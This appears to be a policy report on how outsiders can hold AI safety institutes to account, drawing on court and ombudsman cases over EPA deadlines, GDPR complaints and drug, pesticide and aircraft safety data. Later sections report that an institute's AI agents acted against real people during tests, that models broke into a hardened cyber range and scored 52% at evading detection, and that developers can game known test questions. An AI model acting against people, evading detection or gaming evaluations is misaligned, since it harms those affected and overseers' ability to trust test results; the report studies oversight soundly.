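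Critics say the suits let litigants set the EPA's agenda. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, complained of a "sue-and-settle process that overwhelms regulatory agencies". Kovacs (2015), giving the US Chamber of Commerce's view in *Examining the Federal Regulatory System to Improve Accountability, Transparency and Integrity*, rejected GAO's conclusion that settlements have only a limited effect on the EPA's priorities. GAO also recorded the concern that the public has no part in the negotiations, although the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to invite comments on a proposed settlement.

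The critics' figures strengthen their case. *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence, Climate Change Regulations*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes much regulation, counted 200 rules that the EPA had issued since 1993 under three clean air programmes. It found that 196 were late, by an average of more than five and a half years, and that 212 other tasks were overdue. An agency that far behind has to choose what to do first, and a lawsuit moves one task ahead of others that may matter more. Lawsuits affected nine of 32 major rules, more than a quarter, which gives them considerable influence over the agency's timetable.

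The same backlog is also an argument for the suits. Litigants can only enforce duties that Congress created, and without their suits the EPA would still be choosing what to postpone, with less reason to explain its choices. Companies and trade associations sue as well as environmentalists, and they brought almost half of the cases against the EPA in GAO's earlier count. The suits seem to give outsiders real power over the order of the EPA's work but very little over its quality, so a group that wins a deadline may still get a weak rule.

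British courts will also enforce a deadline set by law. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued because Britain had missed a 2010 deadline for meeting limits on nitrogen dioxide in the air. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered ministers to produce new plans by the end of that year. ClientEarth then went back to the High Court, which twice ruled the government's new plans unlawful.

The European Commission is the only body overseeing AI that has duties with deadlines. Under the AI Act, the code of practice for general-purpose models had to be ready by 2 May 2025, and guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed both deadlines. An American-style law would have let any campaign group sue. EU law does allow a case for failure to act, but a private claimant must show that the missing decision would have affected it directly and individually,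 much as Greenpeace had to. Governments and the European Parliament need not show this. In 2015 Sweden won a ruling that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, two years after they were due. A watchdog that wants to enforce a deadline in the AI Act will probably have to persuade a government or the Parliament to sue.

No statute sets deadlines for the British and American AI institutes. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing models, but executive orders normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges can order an agency to act only when a law requires it to take a specific step. If Congress revives the bill to establish the American institute in law, a clause requiring it to publish each evaluation within a fixed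 number of days would help watchdogs more than a general instruction to be transparent.

### Personal data: a complaint that a court stands behind

European data protection law gives individuals the right to complain to a regulator and to challenge its handling of the complaint in court. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner in June 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed American mass surveillance. He argued that Facebook, whose European base is in Dublin, should not be sending his data to the United States. The commissioner declined to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour protected data adequately.

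Schrems took the commissioner to the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the Court held that a regulator must examine such a complaint with due diligence even when a European Commission decision conflicts with it. If the regulator rejects the complaint, the person must be able to challenge the rejection in court, and if it thinks the complaint is justified, it must be able to go to court itself. Only the Court of Justice can strike down a Commission decision, and it then struck this one down. This was possible because the EU's 1995 data protection directive required regulators to hear claims from anyone. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees independent supervision and an effective remedy, reinforced that duty.

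The ruling made the regulator act, but slowly. The Irish commission fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023 and ordered it to stop the transfers, almost ten years after the complaint. It had proposed no fine, but the other European regulators overruled it. Two months later the European Commission approved a new scheme that allowed transfers to continue.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Data Protection Directive in 2018, spells out the rights that Schrems had to establish. The AI Act also includes a right to complain, but provides very little to enforce it.

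| GDPR | What it allows | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 77 | A person complains to a data protection regulator | Article 85: anyone complains to a national authority, though not to the AI Office as supervisor of models |
| Article 78(1) | A person challenges a regulator's binding decision in court | None for complainants |
| Article 78(2) | A person goes to court if the regulator doesn't handle the complaint, or sends no news for three months | None |
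| Article 80(1) | A non-profit group complains and sues the regulator on a person's behalf | None |
| Article 80(2) | A country may let such groups act without anyone's instructions | Organisations can complain in their own name under Article 85, but with no right to go to court |

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, Schrems's organisation noyb used Article 80 to file complaints for individual users, accusing Facebook and its sister services of forcing people to agree to the use of their data. The Irish commission became the lead regulator and in 2021 proposed to accept Meta's main legal argument and fine Facebook at most €36 million. Regulators in other countries objected. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, overruled the Irish commission, which fined Facebook and Instagram €390 million the next month. The Board also wanted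 a wider investigation, which the Irish commission sued to prevent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

The non-profit group started the case, but the bigger fine came from the Board. The AI Act has no such check on how the Commission supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act but cannot outvote it.

Under Article 78 of the GDPR, people can go to court to make a data protection regulator investigate their complaint properly and give reasons, but they cannot always make it punish a breach. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges must review a regulator's decision on a complaint in full, including its merits. In 2024 it held that a regulator that finds a breach need not always impose a penalty.

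### Counting the stalled cases in Ireland

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns on privacy and other rights, counted cases to find out whether Ireland's Data Protection Commission was failing in general, since individual complaints cannot show this. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which usually makes the commission their lead regulator in the EU. In September 2021 the council reported that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. In 2023 it reported that other European regulators had overruled about three quarters of the commission's decisions in EU cases.

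The Irish commission disputed this account, saying in 2022 that it had concluded about two thirds of the cross-border complaints it led. The figures differ so much partly because the council concentrated on major cases that needed a formal decision, whereas the commission also counted complaints that it had closed by getting the company and the complainant to agree. A regulator can therefore close most of its cases and still leave the important ones open, so neither percentage measures the commission's overall quality.

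The council could not complain to the European Ombudsman about the Irish regulator, because the Ombudsman oversees only EU bodies. Instead it complained in late 2021 about the European Commission, which the EU treaties require to ensure that member states apply EU law. The Ombudsman at the time, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry in February 2022 into whether the Commission was gathering enough information about Ireland. After she closed the inquiry with suggestions for improvement, the Commission said in January 2023 that it would ask every national regulator for an overview of its large cross-border investigations every two months. The council had won closer supervision of the regulators, but the overviews would be strictly confidential, so outsiders still could not see the results.

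In 2025, the European Parliament and EU governments adopted a regulation to address delays. From 2027, lead regulators will normally have 12 or 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, with extra time for complex ones.

A watchdog could repeat the exercise with the AI Office by complaining about it directly to the Ombudsman, but it would have less case data to draw on. Data protection regulators log cross-border cases in a shared system and publish many of their final decisions, whereas the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a list of the investigations it has opened or closed.

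Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and that law applies to the AI Security Institute whenever it handles personal data. A person whom the institute's agents approached during the tests it disclosed in August 2026 could complain to the Information Commissioner and, if the Commissioner did not respond within three months, ask a tribunal to order progress on the complaint. British tribunals have read this power narrowly and will not order a different outcome. The complaint would also cover only the institute's handling of the person's data, not whether its test of the model was safe or well designed.

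## How did outsiders get regulators of medicines, food and aircraft to open their safety data?

Regulators of medicines, pesticides and aircraft can misread evidence, and they rely mainly on tests that manufacturers run and pay for. Anyone who wants to check their verdicts therefore needs the manufacturers' reports. Outsiders have won access to such reports on medicines and pesticides in Europe. In the United States, they sped up the release of vaccine data but failed to get the records on the Boeing 737 MAX.

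### Two anti-obesity drugs

In June 2007 researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, for documents on two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They argued that published accounts of drug trials were often biased. They wanted the trial protocols, which set out how a trial will run, and the clinical study reports, which are the manufacturers' full accounts of the results. A study report can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article on the same trial may be ten pages long.

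EMA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests, and the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, then Nikiforos Diamandouros. According to the Ombudsman's closing decision, EMA argued that competitors could use the reports to start developing similar drugs. It also said that removing patients' personal details would take too much work, because the file on one drug ran to about 500 volumes. Finally, it argued that evaluating medicines was not a responsibility it shared with the public.

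In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the files and found nothing on the drugs' composition or manufacture. The files identified patients only by number. The orlistat studies filled 33 volumes, but the researchers had by then narrowed their request. Denmark's medicines agency had meanwhile agreed to release 56 study reports on another anti-obesity drug, totalling 14,309 pages.

In May 2010 Diamandouros found that EMA's refusal was maladministration. He could only make a recommendation, but in August EMA agreed to release the documents and apply the same principles to later requests. It cited both his reasoning and a recent court ruling. EMA then published a new policy that, according to the European Ombudsman, aimed to give the public much broader access to its documents.

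The researchers had waited more than three years. During that time, EMA had recommended suspending sales of rimonabant but continued to withhold the drug's trial reports. In 2016, researchers from the Copenhagen centre compared the orlistat trial reports with the journal articles and found that the articles covered only 3% to 33% of the adverse events that the trial doctors had recorded.

### Tamiflu

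Another team at Cochrane, the international research network that included the Copenhagen centre, was trying to get reports on Tamiflu, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Governments had stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million. An earlier Cochrane review had concluded that Tamiflu prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this conclusion depended on an article pooling ten Roche trials, most of which Roche had never published in full.

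The Cochrane team reviewing Tamiflu asked Roche for the study reports but rejected its confidentiality terms. In 2011 the team instead obtained about 25,000 pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Those reports were incomplete, apparently because EMA did not hold the rest. The BMJ, a medical journal, campaigned for the full reports, and Roche handed them over in 2013. The Cochrane review of April 2014 used them to analyse 20 Tamiflu trials.

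| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu compared with a placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until adults' symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter, or 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Hospital admissions among adults | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia that trial doctors reported but did not confirm | 1 fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Nausea | 1 extra case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | 1 extra case per 22 people treated |
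| Flu symptoms in people who took it as a preventive | 1 fewer case per 33 people |

These benefits were much smaller than the governments stockpiling the drug had hoped. But most participants had ordinary seasonal flu, so the trials could not show how well the drug would work in a severe pandemic.

A 2015 analysis in The Lancet, with funding from Roche, reached a more favourable conclusion about Tamiflu from Roche's trials. Among people with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those who took Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. The Cochrane team had counted every participant, infected or not, partly because it suspected that the drug interfered with the blood test for infection. Disclosure didn't end the argument, but other researchers could now see that the two analyses differed in which participants they counted.

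The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had seen the trials, had been sceptical long before. It approved a label saying nobody had shown that Tamiflu prevented serious bacterial complications. Health officials elsewhere still cited the pooled article. A sound finding by an AI safety institute could have just as little influence if other agencies see only what the developer has published.

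### How EMA publishes and redacts trial reports

In October 2014 EMA adopted policy 0070. Under this policy it publishes companies' clinical reports without waiting for a request, once it has decided on a medicine or the company has withdrawn its application. Anyone can read the reports on screen after registering, and researchers who identify themselves can download them. EMA planned to publish data on individual patients later but has not started.

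Redaction works in four steps:

1. The company marks each passage that it considers commercially confidential and explains why.
2. EMA accepts or rejects each proposal. It generally does not treat trial results as confidential.
3. The company disguises patients' details and explains its method in a report that EMA also publishes. EMA's guidance treats a 9% chance of identifying a patient as the acceptable limit.
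4. EMA publishes the redacted version.

Readers can't see what EMA has redacted, so they have to trust its judgement. In 2013 the American company AbbVie sued to stop EMA releasing trial reports on its arthritis drug Humira. It dropped the case the next year after EMA agreed to redact some passages. Emily O'Reilly, who was Ombudsman by then, inspected the redactions, which outsiders could not have done, and questioned whether all of them were justified.

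EMA could also suspend the policy because no statute required it. At the end of 2018 it stopped publishing most reports because its move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote had left it short of staff. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines, restarted in September 2023 with drugs containing new active substances, and later widened the scope. Researchers could still request reports in the meantime, but large requests took time. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* went against a researcher who had complained about redactions and slow releases, because the request covered tens of thousands of pages.

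The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation is harder to suspend. It requires companies to put the study report in a public database within 30 days of a medicine's authorisation, and the law firm Bristows expected this to end most lawsuits over study reports. The regulation took effect in January 2022 and has covered every trial under way in the EU since January 2025.

### PTC Therapeutics

Before the new law took effect, companies challenged EMA's approach in court. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, objected when EMA decided to give another company PTC's study report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. EMA had already removed details such as batch numbers, but PTC wanted the courts to presume that the whole report was confidential.

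In January 2020 the EU's top court dismissed PTC's appeal and a similar one about a veterinary medicine, although Gerard Hogan, an independent adviser to the court, had sided with the companies. A company that objects must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would harm it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). The judges also rejected the argument that a report combining published and unpublished data could give a competitor a "roadmap", as the law firm Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* explains.

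A safety report that a developer sends to the AI Office resembles a clinical study report, so the ruling would help someone who requested one, subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The ruling would help less with the Office's file on a suspected breach, because that file resembles the state aid files that the Commission may presume confidential.

### The Pfizer vaccine records

The American dispute over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was mainly about speed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA* (2023) notes that, under FDA rules, all safety and effectiveness data on a licensed vaccine become available immediately except in extraordinary circumstances. In August 2021, just after the FDA approved the vaccine, a new group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked for the data. Its lawyer, Aaron Siri, often represents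 vaccine critics.

According to *Federal Judge Tells FDA it Must Make Public 55,000 Pages a Month*, the FDA estimated that each page would take eight minutes to review and offered to release 500 pages a month, so releasing the whole file would take about 75 years. At eight minutes a page, the monthly review would take about 67 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

In *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas called the request for FDA records one of "paramount public importance". On 6 January 2022 he ordered the agency to produce more than 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 every 30 days. He did not decide which exemptions applied, so the FDA could still redact the pages. The FDA (2022) replied that complying would take at least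 $4 million to $5 million from its other disclosure work, and that it could not guarantee it would meet the schedule. In February Pittman (2022) adopted a revised schedule, which let the agency count extra pages from one month towards the next.

At 55,000 pages a month, the FDA would have released the expected 450,000 pages within a year. The file turned out to be far larger, and the agency was still releasing at least 90,000 pages a month in late 2023. The group had also sued for more vaccine data, which the FDA proposed to release over at least 23.5 years. In May 2023, Pittman again ordered the agency to go faster.

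This success delayed other people's requests for records. The two orders together covered about 5.7 million pages, and in November 2024 a judge in Washington partly granted the FDA's request to postpone another group's case because of them (U.S. Department of Justice's *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024)). Another judge accepted a similar argument in July 2025, by which time the FDA had also lost many staff (U.S. Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025)).

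The records also showed how easily people can misuse raw safety data. One Pfizer document listed 1,223 deaths among people who had reported problems after vaccination. Vaccine opponents presented these as deaths caused by the vaccine, although such reports record whatever happened after an injection, whether or not the vaccine caused it. An institute that published transcripts of AI tests could expect similar misuse, which is a reason to publish an explanation with the data. The FDA had less control over the explanation once it was releasing pages under a court order.

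The FDA has since opened some records without a lawsuit. In July 2025 it published about 200 letters explaining why it had declined to approve drugs, and in September it said it would release new ones promptly.

### Glyphosate and the EU's food safety law

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the EU, published its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA attributed the disagreement partly to studies that the other agency had not assessed. Many of those studies were unpublished and belonged to the manufacturers, so outsiders could not check the explanation.

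Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala of Finland, asked for the documents in March 2016. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the request at first covered about 1,500 studies, and the members narrowed it to those on cancer. EFSA eventually identified 75 unpublished ones and released their raw data and tables of results, but withheld the methods and discussion sections because the companies had invested heavily in the studies. It argued that outsiders could check its work with the released material, but a count of tumours in mice is hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory ran the experiment. The members sued over the 12 studies that mattered most to EFSA's conclusion.

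Another requester, Anthony Tweedale, asked EFSA in 2014 for two toxicity studies that helped determine how much glyphosate people can safely consume each day, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. On 7 March 2019 the General Court annulled EFSA's refusals in both cases.

The requesters won because EU environmental law has a special rule for information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The law presumes that the public interest in disclosing such information outweighs a company's commercial interests, as De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so it counts as an emission. The judges held that the public is entitled to know what an emission consists of and how it could affect the environment. EFSA therefore could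 not refuse access to protect the companies' investment.

This helps little with AI, because a model's ability to plan a cyber-attack is not an emission. Lawmakers would have to create a comparable presumption for information about dangers to life.

Lawmakers did act on food. A European citizens' initiative, #StopGlyphosate, gathered more than a million signatures and prompted a review of the rules, according to World Law Group's *Strengthened Transparency in the EU General Food Law Regulation* (2019). This led to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since 27 March 2021. Silano and Silano point out in *New Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* that one of its aims was to address the distrust that arises because applicants pay for the studies the European Food Safety Authority relies on.

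The regulation changed three things:

- EFSA publishes the studies in an application early in its assessment, without waiting for a request. A company can ask it to withhold only certain kinds of information, such as a manufacturing process, and must show that disclosure could cause significant harm.
- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies when they commission them, so a company cannot quietly drop one that turns out badly.
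- EFSA consults the public on the studies, so outsiders can point to other evidence before it reaches a conclusion.

A similar duty to notify would let outsiders see which of the British institute's evaluations never led to a report, without revealing the tasks or the results.

Disclosure has not changed the EU's decision on glyphosate. In 2021 two researchers at the Medical University of Vienna, working for the campaign group SumOfUs, reviewed 53 of the companies' studies on genetic damage and judged only two fully reliable. EFSA reviewed the evidence again and in 2023 found no critical concern, and the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033. But critics can now say which studies they think are weak, and EFSA has to defend relying on them.

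### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, grounded the plane and had Boeing change its design. In October 2019 Flyers' Rights, a passenger group, requested records of the FAA's review so that independent experts could assess the changes.

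The FAA found 49,000 pages. The group cut that to 9,443 by narrowing its request to the records the agency would rely on when it let the plane fly again. According to the trial judge, Kollar-Kotelly (2021), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc et al v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the FAA then withheld 37 documents in full and redacted 38 more, claiming the exemption for confidential business information. She ruled for the agency, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld her decision on 30 June 2023, in a ruling summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023).

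| What Flyers' Rights argued | How the appeal judges answered |
|---|---|
| The FAA's head had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised the "most open book", so Boeing could not expect secrecy | General promises fall far short of an explicit commitment to release these documents |
| The FAA wrote some of the comments itself | Releasing those comments would reveal information that Boeing had supplied |
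| Boeing's ways of proving that it complied with the rules were a kind of secret law | Boeing developed them for this aircraft, and they bind nobody else |
| The FAA could have released more of each document | Only meaningless fragments would have remained |

Six experts had sworn that they could not judge the plane's safety without the records. Kollar-Kotelly replied that the records' importance to outside scrutiny had "no bearing" on whether the law required disclosure. Boeing also claimed that even its tables of contents gave competitors a roadmap to its methods. A similar argument failed in the PTC case, but Boeing's succeeded.

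Paul Hudson, the group's president, said the ruling "guts" the Freedom of Information Act and called on Congress to require the release of flight test protocols and results (Fierce Electronics' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA*). He planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, but the ruling still stands. The FAA pointed to its 92-page preliminary summary of its findings, published in 2020. The summary describes the agency's reasoning, but outsiders need Boeing's data to test it.

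Congress had more success. A House of Representatives committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, and published messages in which Boeing employees mocked the plane's design and the regulator. The committee could issue subpoenas, and the exemptions that defeated Flyers' Rights do not let an agency withhold records from Congress.

Anyone who asks for the American AI centre's test reports will have to deal with this ruling, since those reports may also reveal what a developer supplied. But the appeal judges accepted that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without exposing the company's data, and they expect it to give reasons when it can't. The centre would find it harder to justify withholding a bare success rate than a full technical report.

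### Did companies stop cooperating?

Regulators and companies have often warned that disclosure would make companies less willing to share information or develop new products. There is little direct evidence on this, but the record in medicines does not support the warning. EMA recommended 82 medicines for approval in 2014, the year it adopted policy 0070, and 114 in 2024. Many other things affect those totals, including scientific progress, so they show only that recommendations did not collapse.

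The lawsuits are better evidence, because the companies that brought them had a strong incentive to prove harm. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the court in the PTC case agreed with the agency that nobody had established a concrete risk to the companies' commercial interests. That finding concerned particular reports on particular products, so it doesn't show that publishing trial data never helps a competitor. A company that abandons a project because of disclosure would also probably not announce it.

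Companies cannot sell a medicine in the EU without submitting its trial data, or a pesticide without submitting its safety studies. These cases are therefore a poor guide to the British and American AI institutes, to which developers send models voluntarily. They are a better guide to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information.

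## What access do watchdogs need, and which secrets should stay secret?

Flyers' Rights lost its case because the records it wanted were full of Boeing's technical data. A watchdog can answer many questions about an AI safety institute with much less sensitive information. For example, to find out whether an adviser had a conflict of interest, it needs a register of interests, not test data. The table lists six kinds of access, from least to most sensitive.

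| What outsiders could see | What a watchdog would use it for | Harm that disclosure could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, agreements with companies, conflicts of interest | Finding out who can influence the institute | Little, apart from private facts about staff | Redact personal details |
| Test protocols and budgets | Judging whether a test could have found the danger | Developers could train models on the tasks | Publish the method and budget, but not the tasks |
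| Results and the list of models tested | Spotting missing reports and checking official claims | Rivals could learn about an unreleased product | Wait until the model's launch |
| Advice to companies and what they did with it | Finding out whether testing changed anything | Attackers could exploit flaws that nobody has fixed | Wait until the company fixes the flaw or a deadline passes |
| Transcripts and raw data | Detecting cheating, broken tools and weak elicitation | Readers could copy attack methods or learn how to make weapons | Let a few people read them in a secure room |
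| Access to the models | Repeating the test | Misuse, theft or accidents | Let vetted researchers work under supervision |

The order is only a rough guide, since the protocol for a biological weapons test may be more dangerous than the transcript of a maths test. But most questions about an institute's conduct concern its agreements, methods, results or advice, which outsiders can study without access to a model.

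The US government crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Crash-test data doesn't help criminals, but a transcript of an AI model breaking into a network might. The comparison supports publishing an AI safety institute's results but not its transcripts.

### Four arguments for secrecy

Officials and companies argue that publishing records would spread dangerous knowledge, harm national security, expose trade secrets or make companies stop volunteering their models. These arguments justify keeping some records secret, but not others.

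| | Dangerous knowledge | National security | Trade secrets | Companies' withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, agreements, conflicts | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Protocols and budgets | For the tasks themselves | For classified tasks and thresholds | Rarely | Rarely |
| Results and list of models | Rarely | Rarely | Until launch | Weakly |
| Advice and response | Until the company fixes the flaw | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
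| Transcripts and raw data | Yes, for dangerous subjects | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
| Access to the models | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |

The best reason to withhold transcripts is that they can contain dangerous knowledge. On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in by forming hypotheses, testing them and building or repairing their own tools. A transcript of such a run would be close to instructions for attacking a well-protected network. Because the weaknesses were not invented for the test, some may also exist in real networks.

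The headline results contain none of that method. Criminals can learn from them which model is worth misusing and that a successful run can cost as little as $168, but everyone else can learn what to prepare for. When the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's design, told British organisations to look again at their risk assessments.

The argument against giving outsiders a dangerous model is also strong. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its AI agents had acted against real people, and it tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming. A campaign group with the same model would need the same precautions.

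National security claims are harder to assess because officials seldom have to explain the danger. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's weapons testing office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website to a network that requires a military identity card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

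AI does make such work easier. But almost any true fact could be one of the pieces, so the argument could justify keeping almost anything secret. Foreign intelligence services had also had years to copy the reports. The Pentagon had cut the office's staff from 126 to 30, so the public lost the reports just when it had more reason to check the office's work. Officials had taken the same reports down after the attacks of September 2001, but only briefly, and they still gave news organisations paper copies.

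The American AI centre may stay silent for similar reasons. Hindustan Times reported that analysts thought the centre was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. The Information reported that officials have also refused to release key documents on the White House's testing framework. Security concerns could justify withholding classified benchmarks or a list of the systems a model can break into, but they cannot easily justify secrecy about a scheme's legal basis and are a weak reason for hiding headline results. By December a British report on how well OpenAI's models attack networks was public, so American silence on that subject would protect little.

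Even partial access to a model can expose trade secrets about how a company builds it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

There is less reason to keep test scores for a released model secret, because companies and private testers publish them too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's average success rates by type of task, including 100% for simulated network attacks and 52% for evading detection. A government tester's figures for the same model would reveal no more about how OpenAI built it. Before launch, a model's existence can be a commercial secret, but that reason for withholding scores no longer applies after release.

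Watchdogs worry most that companies will withdraw access, but the events of 2026 support this argument less than one might expect. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without giving them to the British institute. If Politico is right that the White House asked the companies to withhold the models, fear of publicity had little to do with it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model, though neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote.

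OpenAI did not permanently cut off the British institute. The Zero Energy tests ran with the models' safeguards off, which the institute could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's help, and the institute published alarming results. OpenAI also urged US officials to preserve the American centre's power and give it more resources, even though the centre had been publishing its findings.

Companies probably offer this support partly because they would rather deal with a civilian tester they know than with security officials who could delay a launch. Their behaviour suggests that they tolerate published results, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept publication of the advice they ignored.

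An institute can also discourage companies from withdrawing cooperation by publicly listing their refusals beside the models it has tested. A company could then no longer punish the institute without anybody noticing.

### What an outside reviewer needs

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny of AI companies, under the acronym ASPIRE. With some changes, they also apply to outside scrutiny of an AI safety institute.

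- Access: A company's reviewers need the model and information about how the company built it. An institute's reviewers mostly need its protocols, logs and correspondence.
- Searching attitude: Reviewers should look for unknown problems, because a company can game a checklist, as Volkswagen did by designing cars that met emissions limits only during tests. Reviewers of an institute should try to prove a published result wrong.
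- Proportionality: Riskier models deserve more scrutiny. With an institute, scrutiny should grow with how much others rely on its verdict.
- Independence: The company must give up some control over who the reviewers are and how they are paid, what they examine, what they can see and what happens to their findings.
- Resources: Reviewers need time, money and computing power.
- Expertise: No single team knows enough about every risk, so reviewers need a range of backgrounds.

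The need for independent scrutiny applies to institutes and regulators almost exactly as it does to developers. The Commission chooses the experts on the EU's scientific panel and decides whether to act on their alerts. The British institute investigated its own agents' misconduct and published its own account. Both kept some of the control that Anderljung and colleagues want developers to give up. An institute would do better, though not perfectly, if it picked its reviewers but let them choose their questions and publish their findings.

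An institute's reviewers should also ask how much time its evaluators had with each model. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of the leading models of 2023. Two years later, according to Charnock and colleagues, the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers who know this will put less weight on the evaluators' failure to find a problem.

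ASPIRE is a design guide from a workshop paper, and nobody has shown that meeting all six of its requirements produces better audits. The paper warns that poor scrutiny can create false confidence, citing Enron, the American energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why the kind of access matters. They distinguish four main kinds:

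- Black-box access lets an auditor send queries to a model and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind the answers.
- White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its documentation, its training data and the developer's own test results.

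An auditor who can only send queries to a model can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model itself is harmless or a separate filter is blocking its worst answers. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, including strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of. They can also train the model on a small number of harmful examples, which may bring back abilities the developer thought it had removed.

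*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results match how the system behaves in practice, with fewer risks than deeper access. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because queries are enough to show that a model is dangerous but are a poor basis for declaring it safe. For example, running the models was enough to show that they could break into Zero Energy.

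When an institute publishes a reassuring result, watchdogs should therefore ask what access it had. Charnock and colleagues provide terms for describing that access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
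| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

An institute could state the level of access in one line without revealing anything about the model. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match the standards of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice. The code does not define those standards in practical terms, and the AI Office may interpret them differently.

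Watchdogs don't need a model's weights to check an institute. They can get the most help from what Casper and colleagues argue about outside-the-box information. An expert who could read the institute's test plan, its instructions to the model and the doubts its staff raised internally could judge whether the test could have found the danger.

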